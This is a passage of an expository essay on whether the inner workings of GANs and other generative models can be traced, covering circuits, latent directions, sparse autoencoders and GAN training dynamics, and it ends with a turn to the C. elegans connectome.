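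In 2025, researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers first train a replacement for part of the model. The replacement approximates that part's calculations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features are easier to describe in words than the original neurons. A program then calculates how much each active feature directly contributes to each later one.

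To make these contributions add up, the method holds some of the model's other calculations fixed at the values they had for that prompt. Adding up the routes through the kitchen generator likewise requires holding each leaky ReLU and rescaling factor fixed. An attribution graph has the advantage that its steps are features people can often name.

However, the replacement only approximates the original model, so the graph may omit part of the mechanism or include steps that the original does not use. People also have to prune and group the features before they can read the graph. Barez and colleagues give no separate figure for how much of a model's behaviour these graphs explain.

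Image classifiers are closer to the kitchen generator because many of them also use convolutional layers. Circuit research began with such networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a unit that detects curves and feeds later units that detect more complex shapes. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes work by Rajaram and colleagues, who extracted the parts of vision models that recognise particular concepts and changed the models' predictions by editing those parts. But these accounts do not give the share of a classifier's behaviour that the circuits explain, and Barez and colleagues note that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks remain limited.

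The circuit researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that circuits in language models change markedly when researchers rephrase the prompts for the same task. If the circuit changes with the wording, no single circuit can fully explain how the model performs the task.

### Circuits in another kind of generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is closer to a GAN in what it does. Its encoder compresses an input into a few latent numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them. The decoder can also generate new examples, much like a GAN's generator. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained 75 VAEs, each with ten latent numbers, on four tabular datasets and one dataset of simple images.

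Roy and colleagues define a circuit more loosely than Kowalska and Kwaśnicka do, as a set of latent numbers and the encoder pathways that lead to them from one group of input features. Their measure of modularity is 1 if each latent number responds to only one group and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. The average was 0.125 for images and 0.092 for tables. Over all 75 networks it was 0.099, compared with 0.080 when they assigned the input features to groups at random. Most latent numbers therefore responded to several groups, and they describe the circuits as distributed.

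Roy and colleagues froze one encoder layer at a time at its original activations, then changed the input and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Almost 100% of it disappeared for every layer. They explain that this follows from the design, because every signal has to pass through each layer in turn and freezing any of them blocks it. The percentage is therefore not a share of behaviour explained. The same would happen in the kitchen generator. Freezing all 512 units of layer 5 would stop any change to the latent vector from reaching the picture, but it would not show which of those units produced the window.

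The study also reveals less about the decoder, the part that resembles a GAN's generator. Roy and colleagues varied each latent number and measured how much the output changed, but they traced layers only in the encoder.

### What a circuit in a GAN would require

A brief literature search found no GAN in which anyone had traced a circuit from the latent vector to an object in the picture, though a longer search might find one. The door in the sky would be a good first case to trace.

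Patching requires two runs that differ in one respect. With a language model, a researcher can change one word in a sentence. Random latent vectors do not come in such pairs, but researchers can create pairs by intervening, as Bau and colleagues did with the 15 pairs of kitchens. For the door, one run would generate an ordinary church picture and the other would generate the same picture with the door units forced on. The number of door pixels a segmenter finds could measure success.

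The computation needed to trace connections between units may be manageable. If the church generator has the same layer sizes as the kitchen generator, it has about 1.3 million connections between units after layer 4, and testing them one by one would take at least that many runs. Barez and colleagues describe a faster method that estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs and one round of backpropagation. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to each signal, so it can miss effects that depend on several signals together. Anyone using it would have to check the most promising connections, and combinations of them, by patching them.

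The list of connections would omit the effects of rescaling, even though rescaling could let a strong sky unit weaken a door unit.

Even a complete circuit might be hard to interpret, because most of the units in layer 5 of the kitchen generator have no label. If the church generator is similar, the path from the door units to the empty sky would pass mostly through unlabeled units.

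## Do directions explain more than neurons?

Adding 0.6 to the first latent number and 0.8 to the second moves the latent vector along a direction. Researchers have found directions that make a generated person look older or face a different way, although changing any single latent number does neither.

### Why a latent number need not mean anything

Suppose a generator has only two latent numbers, a and b, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

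```
p = (a + b) / √2
q = (a − b) / √2
```

Both p and q have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes them independent because they are built from Gaussians in this way. The pair p and q therefore has the same distribution as the pair a and b.

Suppose that a sets the size of the window and b sets the colour of the cupboards. A second generator could take p and q as input and undo the rotation in its first layer. It would make the same kitchens equally often, so the discriminator's average scores and the GAN objective would be the same for both generators. But in the second generator, p and q would each change both the window and the cupboards. With 512 latent numbers, there are infinitely many possible rotations.

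This argument covers only the objective. Training might still favour particular coordinates, because many training algorithms adjust the step size for each weight separately and so treat the original coordinates differently from rotated ones.

Some evidence seems to support the idea that individual latent coordinates are meaningful. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, studied a GAN that generates small pictures of clothing from 100 latent coordinates. They varied one coordinate at a time and measured how much a classifier's score for each type of clothing changed. Only a few coordinates had a large effect on the score for any one type.

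However, the direction for "trousers" would show much the same pattern if it were random. The largest of its 100 weights would typically be about four times the median, so a few numbers would stand out by chance. Repeating the test with rotated latent numbers would show whether the original ones were special.

### Locatello's theorem

The rotation argument depends on the Gaussian's symmetry, but a similar result holds without it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, consider any set of two or more independent latent numbers. They prove that there are infinitely many reversible functions f with these two properties:

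```
f(z) has the same distribution as z

∂f_i / ∂z_j ≠ 0   almost everywhere, for every i and j
```

By the second property, changing any one number in z changes every number in f(z). A representation is "disentangled" if each of its numbers tracks one underlying factor, such as window size. If z is the true list of factors, every number in f(z) depends on all of them, yet a generator that takes f(z) as input can produce the same images. A method that learns from images alone cannot distinguish z from f(z), so any representation it finds must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

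This also works without rotational symmetry, as with uniform random numbers, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If we stretch each number in an independent pair so that it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair, and then reverse the stretching, the new numbers are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both of the old ones. For example, 0.84 and 0.5 become roughly 1 and 0 after the stretching, 0.71 and 0.71 after the rotation, and 0.76 and 0.76 after the stretching is reversed.

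The theorem assumes that the latent numbers are independent and that the method has no labels and makes no further assumptions about the model or the data. Locatello and colleagues call such assumptions "inductive biases" and conclude that disentanglement needs them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem does not account for the structure of real images, and that this structure may lead some models towards the true factors.

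Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. All the models were variational autoencoders, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often GANs find the true factors, although the theorem applies to both.

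People can still find a meaningful direction after training. In the second kitchen generator, raising p and q by equal amounts enlarges the window without changing the cupboards. Finding that direction requires more information, and the simplest source is a set of labels.

### Age, gender and glasses

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN and used a network trained on labelled photographs to score each one for age, gender, smile, glasses and head direction. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 latent vectors with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. A linear support vector machine, which fits a flat boundary between two groups, separated most of the high-scoring vectors from the low-scoring ones.

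The direction, n, is the line at right angles to that boundary. It has 512 weights and length 1. To edit a face, they add a multiple of it to the latent vector:

```
score of z for the attribute  =  n · z
edited latent vector          =  z + α n
```

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For example, raising α makes the person look older, and lowering it makes them look younger.

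The boundaries classified 95.6% to 100% of held-out clear cases correctly. Over nearly all the generated faces, including ambiguous ones, accuracy fell to between 75.3% and 90.3%. The 80.1% accuracy for glasses is hard to interpret because few of the generated faces wore them, so always answering "no glasses" might have done as well.

Shen and colleagues then measured how much the directions overlapped. Two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0, and identical ones have an overlap of 1. If the attributes really depend on z in a linear way, this overlap should equal the correlation between the attributes across the generated faces, because the latent numbers are independent with equal variance. The two were close:

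| Attributes | Overlap of directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Head direction and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.04, so the first three figures are far too large to be due to chance. Shen and colleagues attribute these overlaps partly to the training photographs, in which older men were more likely to wear glasses. Making a face older could therefore also make it more masculine or add glasses.

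They correct a direction by subtracting the unwanted part. A step of length 1 along the age direction raises the glasses score by 0.38. Subtracting 0.38 times the glasses direction cancels that rise and leaves about 86% of the increase in the age score (1 − 0.38² ≈ 0.86). In their example pictures, the corrected directions changed one attribute with little effect on the others.

The correction failed in StyleGAN's second latent space, w. The age direction there still added glasses, but it was already almost at right angles to the glasses direction, so the correction had almost nothing to subtract. Two directions can therefore be almost at right angles and still produce the same change in the picture.

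The face also no longer looked like the same person once the latent vector was more than about five units from the boundary. Fewer than one in a million random latent vectors lie that far out, so the generator had hardly any training there.

### Searching without labels

InfoGAN, which Chen, Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the training instead of searching for directions afterwards. It sets aside a few of the generator's input numbers as a "code" and trains an extra network to recover the code from the generated image. The generator gets a better score when the extra network succeeds, so it learns to give the code a visible effect. The training needs no labels, but people have to look at the images to find out what each code number does.

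Locatello's theorem still applies to this extra score. The score rises with the mutual information between code and image, and mixing the code numbers in a reversible way doesn't change that information. Any tendency to keep factors apart must come from other choices, such as giving one code number exactly ten possible values when the images show the digits 0 to 9.

Other methods, such as GANSpace, start with a finished generator. GANSpace uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Principal component analysis would find nothing useful in z, because z follows a symmetric Gaussian, which varies equally in every direction. According to *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020), GANSpace instead analyses StyleGAN's intermediate latent vectors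 or the activations inside BigGAN, then applies the resulting directions to chosen layers.

SeFa needs no images at all. It examines the table of weights, A, that converts w into the settings for StyleGAN's layers, and looks for the directions that A stretches most:

```
find n of length 1 that makes | A n | as large as possible
answer: the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue
```

Suppose w had two numbers and A turned (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). If both numbers changed equally, A would triple the length of the change. If one rose and the other fell by the same amount, A would keep the length the same, so SeFa would rank the first direction higher.

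Voynov and Babenko (2020) trained a set of the generator's directions together with a second network. This network compares a picture with a version shifted along one of the directions, and predicts which direction it was and how large the shift was. Training favours directions with distinctive effects because they are easier to identify.

These three methods avoid the problem with individual latent numbers because they use the generator's responses or weights. If someone rotated SeFa's inputs and adjusted the weights to match, its directions would rotate too and make the same edits. But a direction could vary a lot, have a large effect and be easy to recognise without having a single meaning, for example if it always added age and glasses together. Wu and colleagues also point out that users of such unsupervised methods have to search many candidates by hand for the meaningful ones.

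### One channel for grey hair

Wu and colleagues looked for a simpler kind of control in StyleGAN2. At each layer, the generator converts w into "styles", most of which set the strength of one unit across the whole picture. A generator of 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images has 9,088 styles, of which 6,048 act on ordinary units and 3,040 on the steps that convert units into colour.

To compare the styles with the two latent vectors, they generated 500,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers for 31 attributes. They then trained a predictor for each attribute. Disentanglement is high if each number helps to predict at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one number:

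| Numbers examined | Disentanglement | Completeness | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Latent vector w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Styles | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

They also searched for styles with a local effect. For each of 1,000 images, they used backpropagation to find which parts of the picture would change most if a style changed slightly, and a segmenter to identify what was there. A style counted as local if it mostly affected one kind of region, such as hair, and affected the next most common kind less than half as often. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 styles (30.9%) were local, compared with 15.3% in a car generator and 7.8% in a bedroom generator.

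Another search began with attributes. For each of 26 attributes, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 faces that clearly had it, ranked the styles by how far and how consistently they differed from the average, and tested the top 30 by hand. For 16 of the attributes, they found at least one style that changed the attribute without visibly changing much else. Grey hair had one such style, and fringes had eight, each producing a different kind of fringe.

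The search found no single style for the other ten attributes, which included youth, high cheekbones and brown hair. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each had their own style, so making someone look younger meant changing several styles at once. The search by region found eyebrow styles that the search by attribute had missed.

Wu and colleagues then compared their single styles with directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN for gender, grey hair and lipstick. They changed the target attribute by equal amounts and measured how much classifiers for other attributes responded. The single styles caused the least unwanted change for all three. However, the classifiers also entangle attributes. The lipstick classifier could score a man wearing lipstick as having none.

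### Does this bring back the unit-by-unit reading?

A style sets the strength of a unit, so the grey-hair result links one unit to one visible attribute more neatly than the church experiments did, where removing 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels. This difference may come as much from what the two studies tested as from the network. Wu and colleagues tested whether changing one style was enough to turn hair grey, while Bau and colleagues tested whether trees could still appear without certain units. A comparable test would hold the grey-hair style at a low value and count how many grey-haired people the generator still produced.

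Most styles also remain unexplained. By this measure, fewer than a third of the face generator's ordinary styles were local, and none of the 3,040 colour styles were. Even among the ten most local styles for each region, Wu and colleagues judged that only four for the neck and four for the ears had a meaningful effect, compared with all ten for eyebrows. They made these judgements themselves and call them subjective.

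The styles do not work independently either. All 9,088 come from the 512 numbers in w, so most combinations of them never occur during training. When Wu and colleagues searched for styles that would reproduce a real photograph, they got the closest copy by letting every style vary freely, but edits to that copy had the worst artifacts. A grey-hair style therefore works as a simple control only while the other styles have values that normally occur together.

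### How StyleGAN's layers divide the work

Researchers can also apply a direction to some layers and not others. StyleGAN normally gives every layer the same w, but researchers can give each layer its own copy and change only one. Earlier studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that the first layers control layout, the middle layers objects, and the last layers the final rendering.

In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) tested this on paintings and drawings of shiny and matt objects. Their 10,080 training images covered every combination of 20 shapes, four kinds of lighting, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three artistic styles. They trained StyleGAN2 without labels, then trained a separate encoder to convert each image into 16 vectors, one per layer.

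For each layer, the researchers calculated how much information its vector gave about one factor when the others were already known. They subtracted the result for randomly shuffled labels to correct for chance. Information about shape and lighting was mainly in layers 0 to 5, gloss in layer 6, artistic style in layer 8 and colour in layers 9 to 15. A linear formula using layer 6 ranked images by gloss almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Scrambling that layer's vectors also worsened predictions of gloss more than scrambling any other layer's.

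So the network represented gloss separately from other properties, although it was trained without gloss labels. But Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues had chosen the images so that gloss varied independently of everything else. In an earlier version of the dataset, each level of gloss came from a different hand-painted sphere, and a preliminary network began to group images by brushstroke instead. They had to rebuild the dataset to keep the brushstrokes constant. Age and glasses are entangled for a similar reason, since photographs of real people do not cover every combination of traits.

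The separate encoder also complicates the result. An ordinary w reaches every layer unchanged, so each layer receives the same information about gloss. Finding gloss in layer 6 therefore means that the encoder learned to put that information there, presumably because that layer of the generator uses it most. The example edits support this, since changing the middle layers altered gloss and artistic style, while changing the early and late layers altered other things.

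Diffusion models have no equivalent of w, so anyone looking for directions in one has to look among its activations. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, copied one layer's activations while a model was making one image and inserted them while it made another. Some layers carried over the structure, others the content or the surface details, and no single layer determined the whole picture. The layers' roles also varied from model to model.

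### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, as in the triangle of three features in two neurons, principal component analysis would miss some of them, because it finds at most as many directions as there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder can find more. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, h, as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

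```
s  = TopK( W_enc (h − b) + c )     keep the k largest values, set the rest to zero
h' = W_dec s + b                   add up the k chosen directions
```

Training adjusts both tables of weights to make h' as close as possible to h. Each column of W_dec is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and s gives the strength of each feature. In the triangle example, the activations (−0.5, 0.87) would ideally become a strength of 1 for B and 0 for everything else.

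Requiring that only a few features be active is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello's theorem shows is necessary. If two features are almost never active together, nearly all the activations on a graph lie along two lines, one for each feature. Describing those points with directions halfway between the lines takes two directions per point instead of one. Rotating the directions therefore makes the description less sparse, whereas it would make no difference for a Gaussian cloud.

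In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the method to SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can make a picture in one step. Its developers trained it partly against a discriminator. Surkov's team generated pictures for 1.5 million prompts and recorded what four parts of the network added at each of 256 positions. For each part, they used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the 1,280 numbers at each position in terms of 5,120 features. In their preferred version, at most 160 features were active at once.

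They then compared features directly with neurons. In one example, they generated a pig and a bunny from nearly identical prompts, selected the features most active in the pig, and inserted them while the network was making the bunny. They repeated this for nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each, and did the same with neurons. A good transfer should bring the picture closer to the new prompt without changing it more than necessary.

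Features gave a better balance than neurons for every kind of edit except deleting an object, where the object sometimes just moved elsewhere. This is fairly direct evidence that directions can isolate visual properties better than neurons do. But copying all the relevant activations, without separating them into features, was also highly effective. As Surkov and colleagues transferred more features, their results approached those of this simpler method. With features, though, people could transfer a few at a time and often see what each one did.

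The features also differed between parts of the network. One part mattered most for adding or changing objects, another for colour, material, background and style. A third had little effect on the edits, and Surkov and colleagues could not say clearly what it did.

These measurements all come from diffusion models. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on layer 5 of the kitchen generator, which has 512 activations at each of 256 positions. They could then test whether turning off its "window" feature removes more windows than turning off unit 314. Until someone makes this comparison on the same GAN, the SDXL Turbo result is only a reason to expect an improvement over single units.

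### Different runs, different features

If features were the network's real building blocks, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites work on language models in which two runs with different random starting weights shared as few as 30% of their features.

Researchers have argued that sparse autoencoders can be made to find more consistent features from one training run to another. Their measure of consistency pairs each feature in one run with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that make the total overlap as large as possible, and then averages the overlaps. A score of 1 means that both runs found the same directions. On activations from a language model, TopK sparse autoencoders scored about 0.80, which is an average overlap and does not mean that 80% of the features were identical.

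Song and colleagues also tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The TopK type scored 0.97 for matching those features, compared with 0.63 for the standard type. However, they had given the autoencoder the right number of features and the right value of k, which nobody knows for a real network. They also prove that two runs must find the same features, apart from order and scale, if each example uses a fixed small number of features, the reconstruction is perfect, and the data include enough different combinations of features.

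Agreement between runs was better for common features than for rare ones, so a researcher who found a feature for a rare kind of window would need to train again and check that it reappeared. Even a feature that always reappears could be a product of the method, since every run is built on the same assumption that few features are active.

### Steering without an explanation

People often test a feature by turning it up and seeing whether the output changes as expected. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe an example in which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, turned up a "transit infrastructure" feature in a language model to five times its usual maximum. The model had suggested walking as the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, but after the change it suggested walking across the bridge.

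Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1, a publicly available language model. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method produces convincing demonstrations in selected cases but is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

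Even reliable steering would not explain the network's intermediate steps, and neither did Bau and colleagues' edits to the weights. A user can add the age direction to the latent vector and predict roughly how the face will change, but still not know which units turn the added direction into wrinkles.

One generator might first compute a person's age and use it to decide on both wrinkles and glasses. Another might compute wrinkles and glasses separately, from latent directions that happen to overlap. Moving along the age direction could add both features in either generator, and the directions could overlap by the same amount. To tell the two generators apart, a researcher would have to intervene on the intermediate layers, for example by blocking the signal for wrinkles and checking whether the glasses still appeared.

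## Can the discriminator and the course of training be traced?

Training sets all of the generator's weights using the discriminator's scores, yet nearly all the GAN experiments described so far examined only the generator's internals. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues explain that they focused on the generator because it has to represent everything needed to imitate the training photographs, while the discriminator learns only how real and generated pictures differ.

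The theory supports this, since the best discriminator for a perfect generator gives every picture the same score, which it can do without units for beds or windows. The discriminator is also harder to experiment on than the generator, because ablating one of its units changes a score instead of a picture that people can look at.

In practice, generators don't match the photographs exactly, so a discriminator may still benefit from detecting objects.

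### What the discriminator detects

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN. The researchers trained a DCGAN on about three million photographs of bedrooms, then used guided backpropagation to examine the first six units in the discriminator's last convolutional layer. This method traces a unit's activation back to the pixels that contributed to it. Some of the units responded to typical parts of a bedroom, especially beds, while units with random weights responded to nothing recognisable. This is encouraging, but it covers only six units, and the researchers judged them by eye.

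For a second test, Radford and colleagues trained another DCGAN on ImageNet and ran labelled CIFAR-10 pictures through its discriminator. They collected 28,672 numbers per picture from its convolutional layers and trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier named the object correctly 82.8% of the time, slightly more often than the best of several simpler methods (82.0%) but less often than a network designed to learn reusable features (84.3%). On photographs of house numbers with only 1,000 labelled examples, the same approach had an error rate of 22.5%, compared with 28.9% for a network with the same architecture that learned from the labels alone.

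The discriminator's activations therefore contain a lot of information about objects, although it was trained only to tell real pictures from generated ones. But a linear classifier can combine thousands of activations, so its success doesn't show that any single unit represents a cat or a digit. Radford and colleagues didn't ablate discriminator units to see which ones affect the score.

A full account of the finished discriminator would still leave out the thousands of earlier versions that the generator learned from. Radford and colleagues noticed that some filters collapsed into "a single oscillating mode" when models were trained for longer. Oscillation is easier to understand in a GAN small enough to solve by hand.

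### Two networks with one weight each

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes such a system, the Dirac-GAN. Every real "photograph" is the number 0. The generator has one weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one weight, ψ, and gives any number x the score ψx. Here a higher score means x is more likely to be generated, the reverse of the usual convention.

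With the simplest loss, a linear one, the objective is the score of the generated number minus the score of the real one:

```
L = ψθ − ψ·0 = θψ
```

The generator changes θ to lower L, and the discriminator changes ψ to raise it. If both take infinitely small steps, they move at these rates:

```
dθ/dt = −ψ
dψ/dt =  θ
```

The solution is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator's output is correct and the discriminator gives every number the same score. The squared distance from that solution is θ² + ψ², and it changes at this rate:

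```
d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = 2θ(−ψ) + 2ψ(θ) = 0
```

The distance therefore never changes, and the pair circles the solution forever. Suppose the pair starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The discriminator's slope, ψ, rises because the generated number is too high, and this pushes θ down. When θ reaches 0, the output is perfect, but the slope is now steepest and keeps pushing θ towards −1. The same then happens in the other direction. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance also stays constant under the original logarithmic loss, which changes only how fast the pair moves.

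Real training takes steps of a definite size. If both weights change at once with a step size of 0.1, the first step from (1, 0) is:

```
θ  =  1 − 0.1 × 0  =  1
ψ  =  0 + 0.1 × 1  =  0.1

θ² + ψ²  =  1 + 0.01  =  1.01
```

Every further step also multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, so the pair spirals outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Mescheder and colleagues found that the pair settled into a stable cycle around the solution when they updated the two networks in turn, as is usual in GAN training.

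Explaining the circling requires both weights and the rule for updating them. When θ passes through 0, the generator produces exactly the right output, and inspecting it alone would not reveal that the output is about to get worse, because the speed of θ depends on ψ. The discriminator would look equally settled at ψ = 0, although θ is then furthest from the solution. A record of θ over the whole of training would show it swinging back and forth, but not what drove it.

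A short calculation is enough to show where training is heading when a GAN has only two weights. Progressive GAN has tens of millions across its two networks, and a researcher could save all of them after every step and still have no comparable formula.

The Dirac-GAN shows that training can circle, but not that it did so for any particular image generator. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof that training without a penalty converges near the solution if the real and generated data are spread throughout the space of possible values. They doubt that this condition holds for natural images, which probably occupy only a thin part of that space. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a practical alternative in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)). In the limit of infinitely small steps, this reaches the Dirac-GAN's solution, though extremely slowly. The version of the Wasserstein loss used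 for Progressive GAN does not converge when applied to the Dirac-GAN, but it produced good image generators.

### A penalty on steep slopes

The circling continues because the discriminator is steepest just when the generator is right. A gradient penalty discourages this by subtracting a multiple of the squared slope from the discriminator's objective. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so a penalty of strength γ changes the equations to:

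```
dψ/dt = θ − γψ

d(θ² + ψ²)/dt = −2γψ²
```

The distance now shrinks whenever the slope isn't zero. The slope can be zero for a moment, as it is at the start, but it stays there only if θ is zero too. The pair therefore spirals inwards. With γ = 1 and simultaneous steps of 0.1 from the same starting point, the squared distances are:

| Steps | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
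| 10 | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 0.00006 |

In an image GAN, the slope measures how much the discriminator's score changes when the pixels change slightly. Mescheder and colleagues studied two penalties on this slope, R1 at real photographs and R2 at generated pictures. They proved that either penalty makes training converge under certain conditions. One condition is that the networks start close enough to the solution, but in real training they start far from it.

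Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, show how much this matters. They trained small GANs on pictures that combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations, and counted how many of these each generator could produce. They also compared the ordinary loss with a relativistic one, which scores each generated picture relative to a real one, an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018):

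| Penalties | Ordinary loss | Relativistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| R1 only | Training diverged | Training diverged |
| R1 and R2 | 693 combinations | 1,000 combinations |

R1 alone is enough for the convergence proof, but training with only R1 broke down early under both losses. The discriminator's slope at generated pictures grew out of control because R1 limits the slope only at real ones. The relativistic loss also needs a penalty, because in the Dirac-GAN the real number always scores 0, so subtracting its score changes nothing and the generator and discriminator circle as before.

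Huang and colleagues used the relativistic loss with both penalties to train R3GAN. They removed the special features of StyleGAN2, updated the design of its layers and reached an FID of 2.75 on 256-by-256 faces, compared with StyleGAN2's 3.78. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses the same recipe to train a GAN for comparison with other models.

However, stable training doesn't make the finished generator easier to interpret. The features Huang and colleagues removed include the second latent vector, w, and the styles, which included the single control for grey hair. They say R3GAN isn't suited to image editing as it stands, because it has no dedicated features for separating one visual property from another.

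### Objects that never appear

A GAN can also fail to reproduce the variety of its training set even when training is stable. In mode collapse, the generator produces little variety, in the extreme case the same picture for every latent vector. In mode dropping, it makes varied pictures but omits some of the kinds found in the training set. Many writers call both problems mode collapse. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, still list mode collapse and failure to converge among the main problems of GAN training.

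Omissions can persist because the discriminator penalizes them only slightly. Suppose that 10% of church photographs contain people, and that a generator matches the other 90% perfectly but never draws a person. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the best possible discriminator gives each of the generator's pictures a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 0.47, of being real. A generator with no omissions would get 0.5. The ideal discriminator also gives every picture without people the same 0.47, so its response to small changes in such a picture doesn't indicate that adding a person would help. Real discriminators can be even less informative. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) cites a proof that a discriminator of limited size cannot, in general, detect mode dropping.

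Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of the relativistic loss in similar terms. Under the ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its pictures just past a single boundary between "generated" and "real", even if they are of only a few kinds. The relativistic loss compares generated pictures with individual real ones, which keeps a boundary near each real picture and makes it harder for the generator to ignore any of them.

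In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for what GANs leave out. They ran a segmenter on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and compared the average area that each kind of object covered. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on kitchens generated too few chairs and extractor hoods.

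They also combined the differences for all objects into one score, which is zero for a perfect match. For bedrooms, the score was 428.4 for an early Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Comparing two samples of real bedroom photographs gave a score of 5.57, so even StyleGAN's score was well above what sampling variation would explain.

These averages don't show what happens to a particular person or fence, and a segmenter might fail to recognise badly drawn people. Bau and colleagues therefore tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs containing the missing objects. Finding a suitable latent vector was too hard, so they searched for activations at an intermediate layer that the later layers would turn into the photograph. The later layers can draw anything the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce a person from any activations, no latent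 vector can produce that person.

The search was more than 99% accurate on 100 generated pictures, for which suitable activations certainly existed. On real photographs, the generator reproduced much of the scene but left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence, as if they weren't there. This is strong evidence that the generator can't draw them, but not proof, because a search that works on generated pictures could still miss a solution for a real photograph.

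Tracing cannot find such an omission, because it links active neurons to something in the picture, and a missing person has neither pixels nor an activation to trace. Ablation doesn't help either, since it measures what disappears when units are switched off. A segmenter also cannot match a unit to "person" if the generated pictures contain no people.

The generator may have no units capable of drawing a large human figure, or it may have some that no latent vector activates in the right combination. The search could set activations that no latent vector produces, so it could have found unused units. But it favoured small changes to the generator's normal activations, so it doesn't settle the question. Either way, people can discover the omission only by comparing the pictures with the training photographs, which neither network stores.

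To explain why the generator never learned to draw these figures, researchers would have to study its training. Bau and colleagues point out that the church generator neglected people even though they were more common in the photographs than some objects it did draw, such as fountains, so rarity isn't a sufficient explanation. Researchers could test copies of the discriminator saved during training by erasing the people from real church photographs and checking whether each copy's score changed. If the score hardly changed, the discriminator gave the generator little feedback that would lead it to draw people. If the score fell sharply, the discriminator had detected the difference, and the researchers would have to find out why the generator didn't learn from it.

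## Can brain activity be traced neuron by neuron?

A researcher can save every version of a GAN during training, rerun any of them exactly and read each weight, but nobody can do this with a living brain. Researchers have come closest with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. White, Southgate and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They cut worms into very thin slices and followed each nerve fibre from one electron-microscope picture to the next.

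A biological neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells, mostly at contact points called synapses. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a substance that makes the next neuron more active (excitation) or less active (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, called a gap junction, current flows directly between the cells. A connectome is a map of neurons and their synapses.

A connectome contains less information than a GAN's file of weights. It shows which neurons touch and how many synapses they share, but often not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. For example, the worm neuron AFD releases a signal that can inhibit its neighbour AIY, but AFD excites AIY overall because it also releases a second kind of signal. Experience can also strengthen or weaken a connection after the microscope images are taken.

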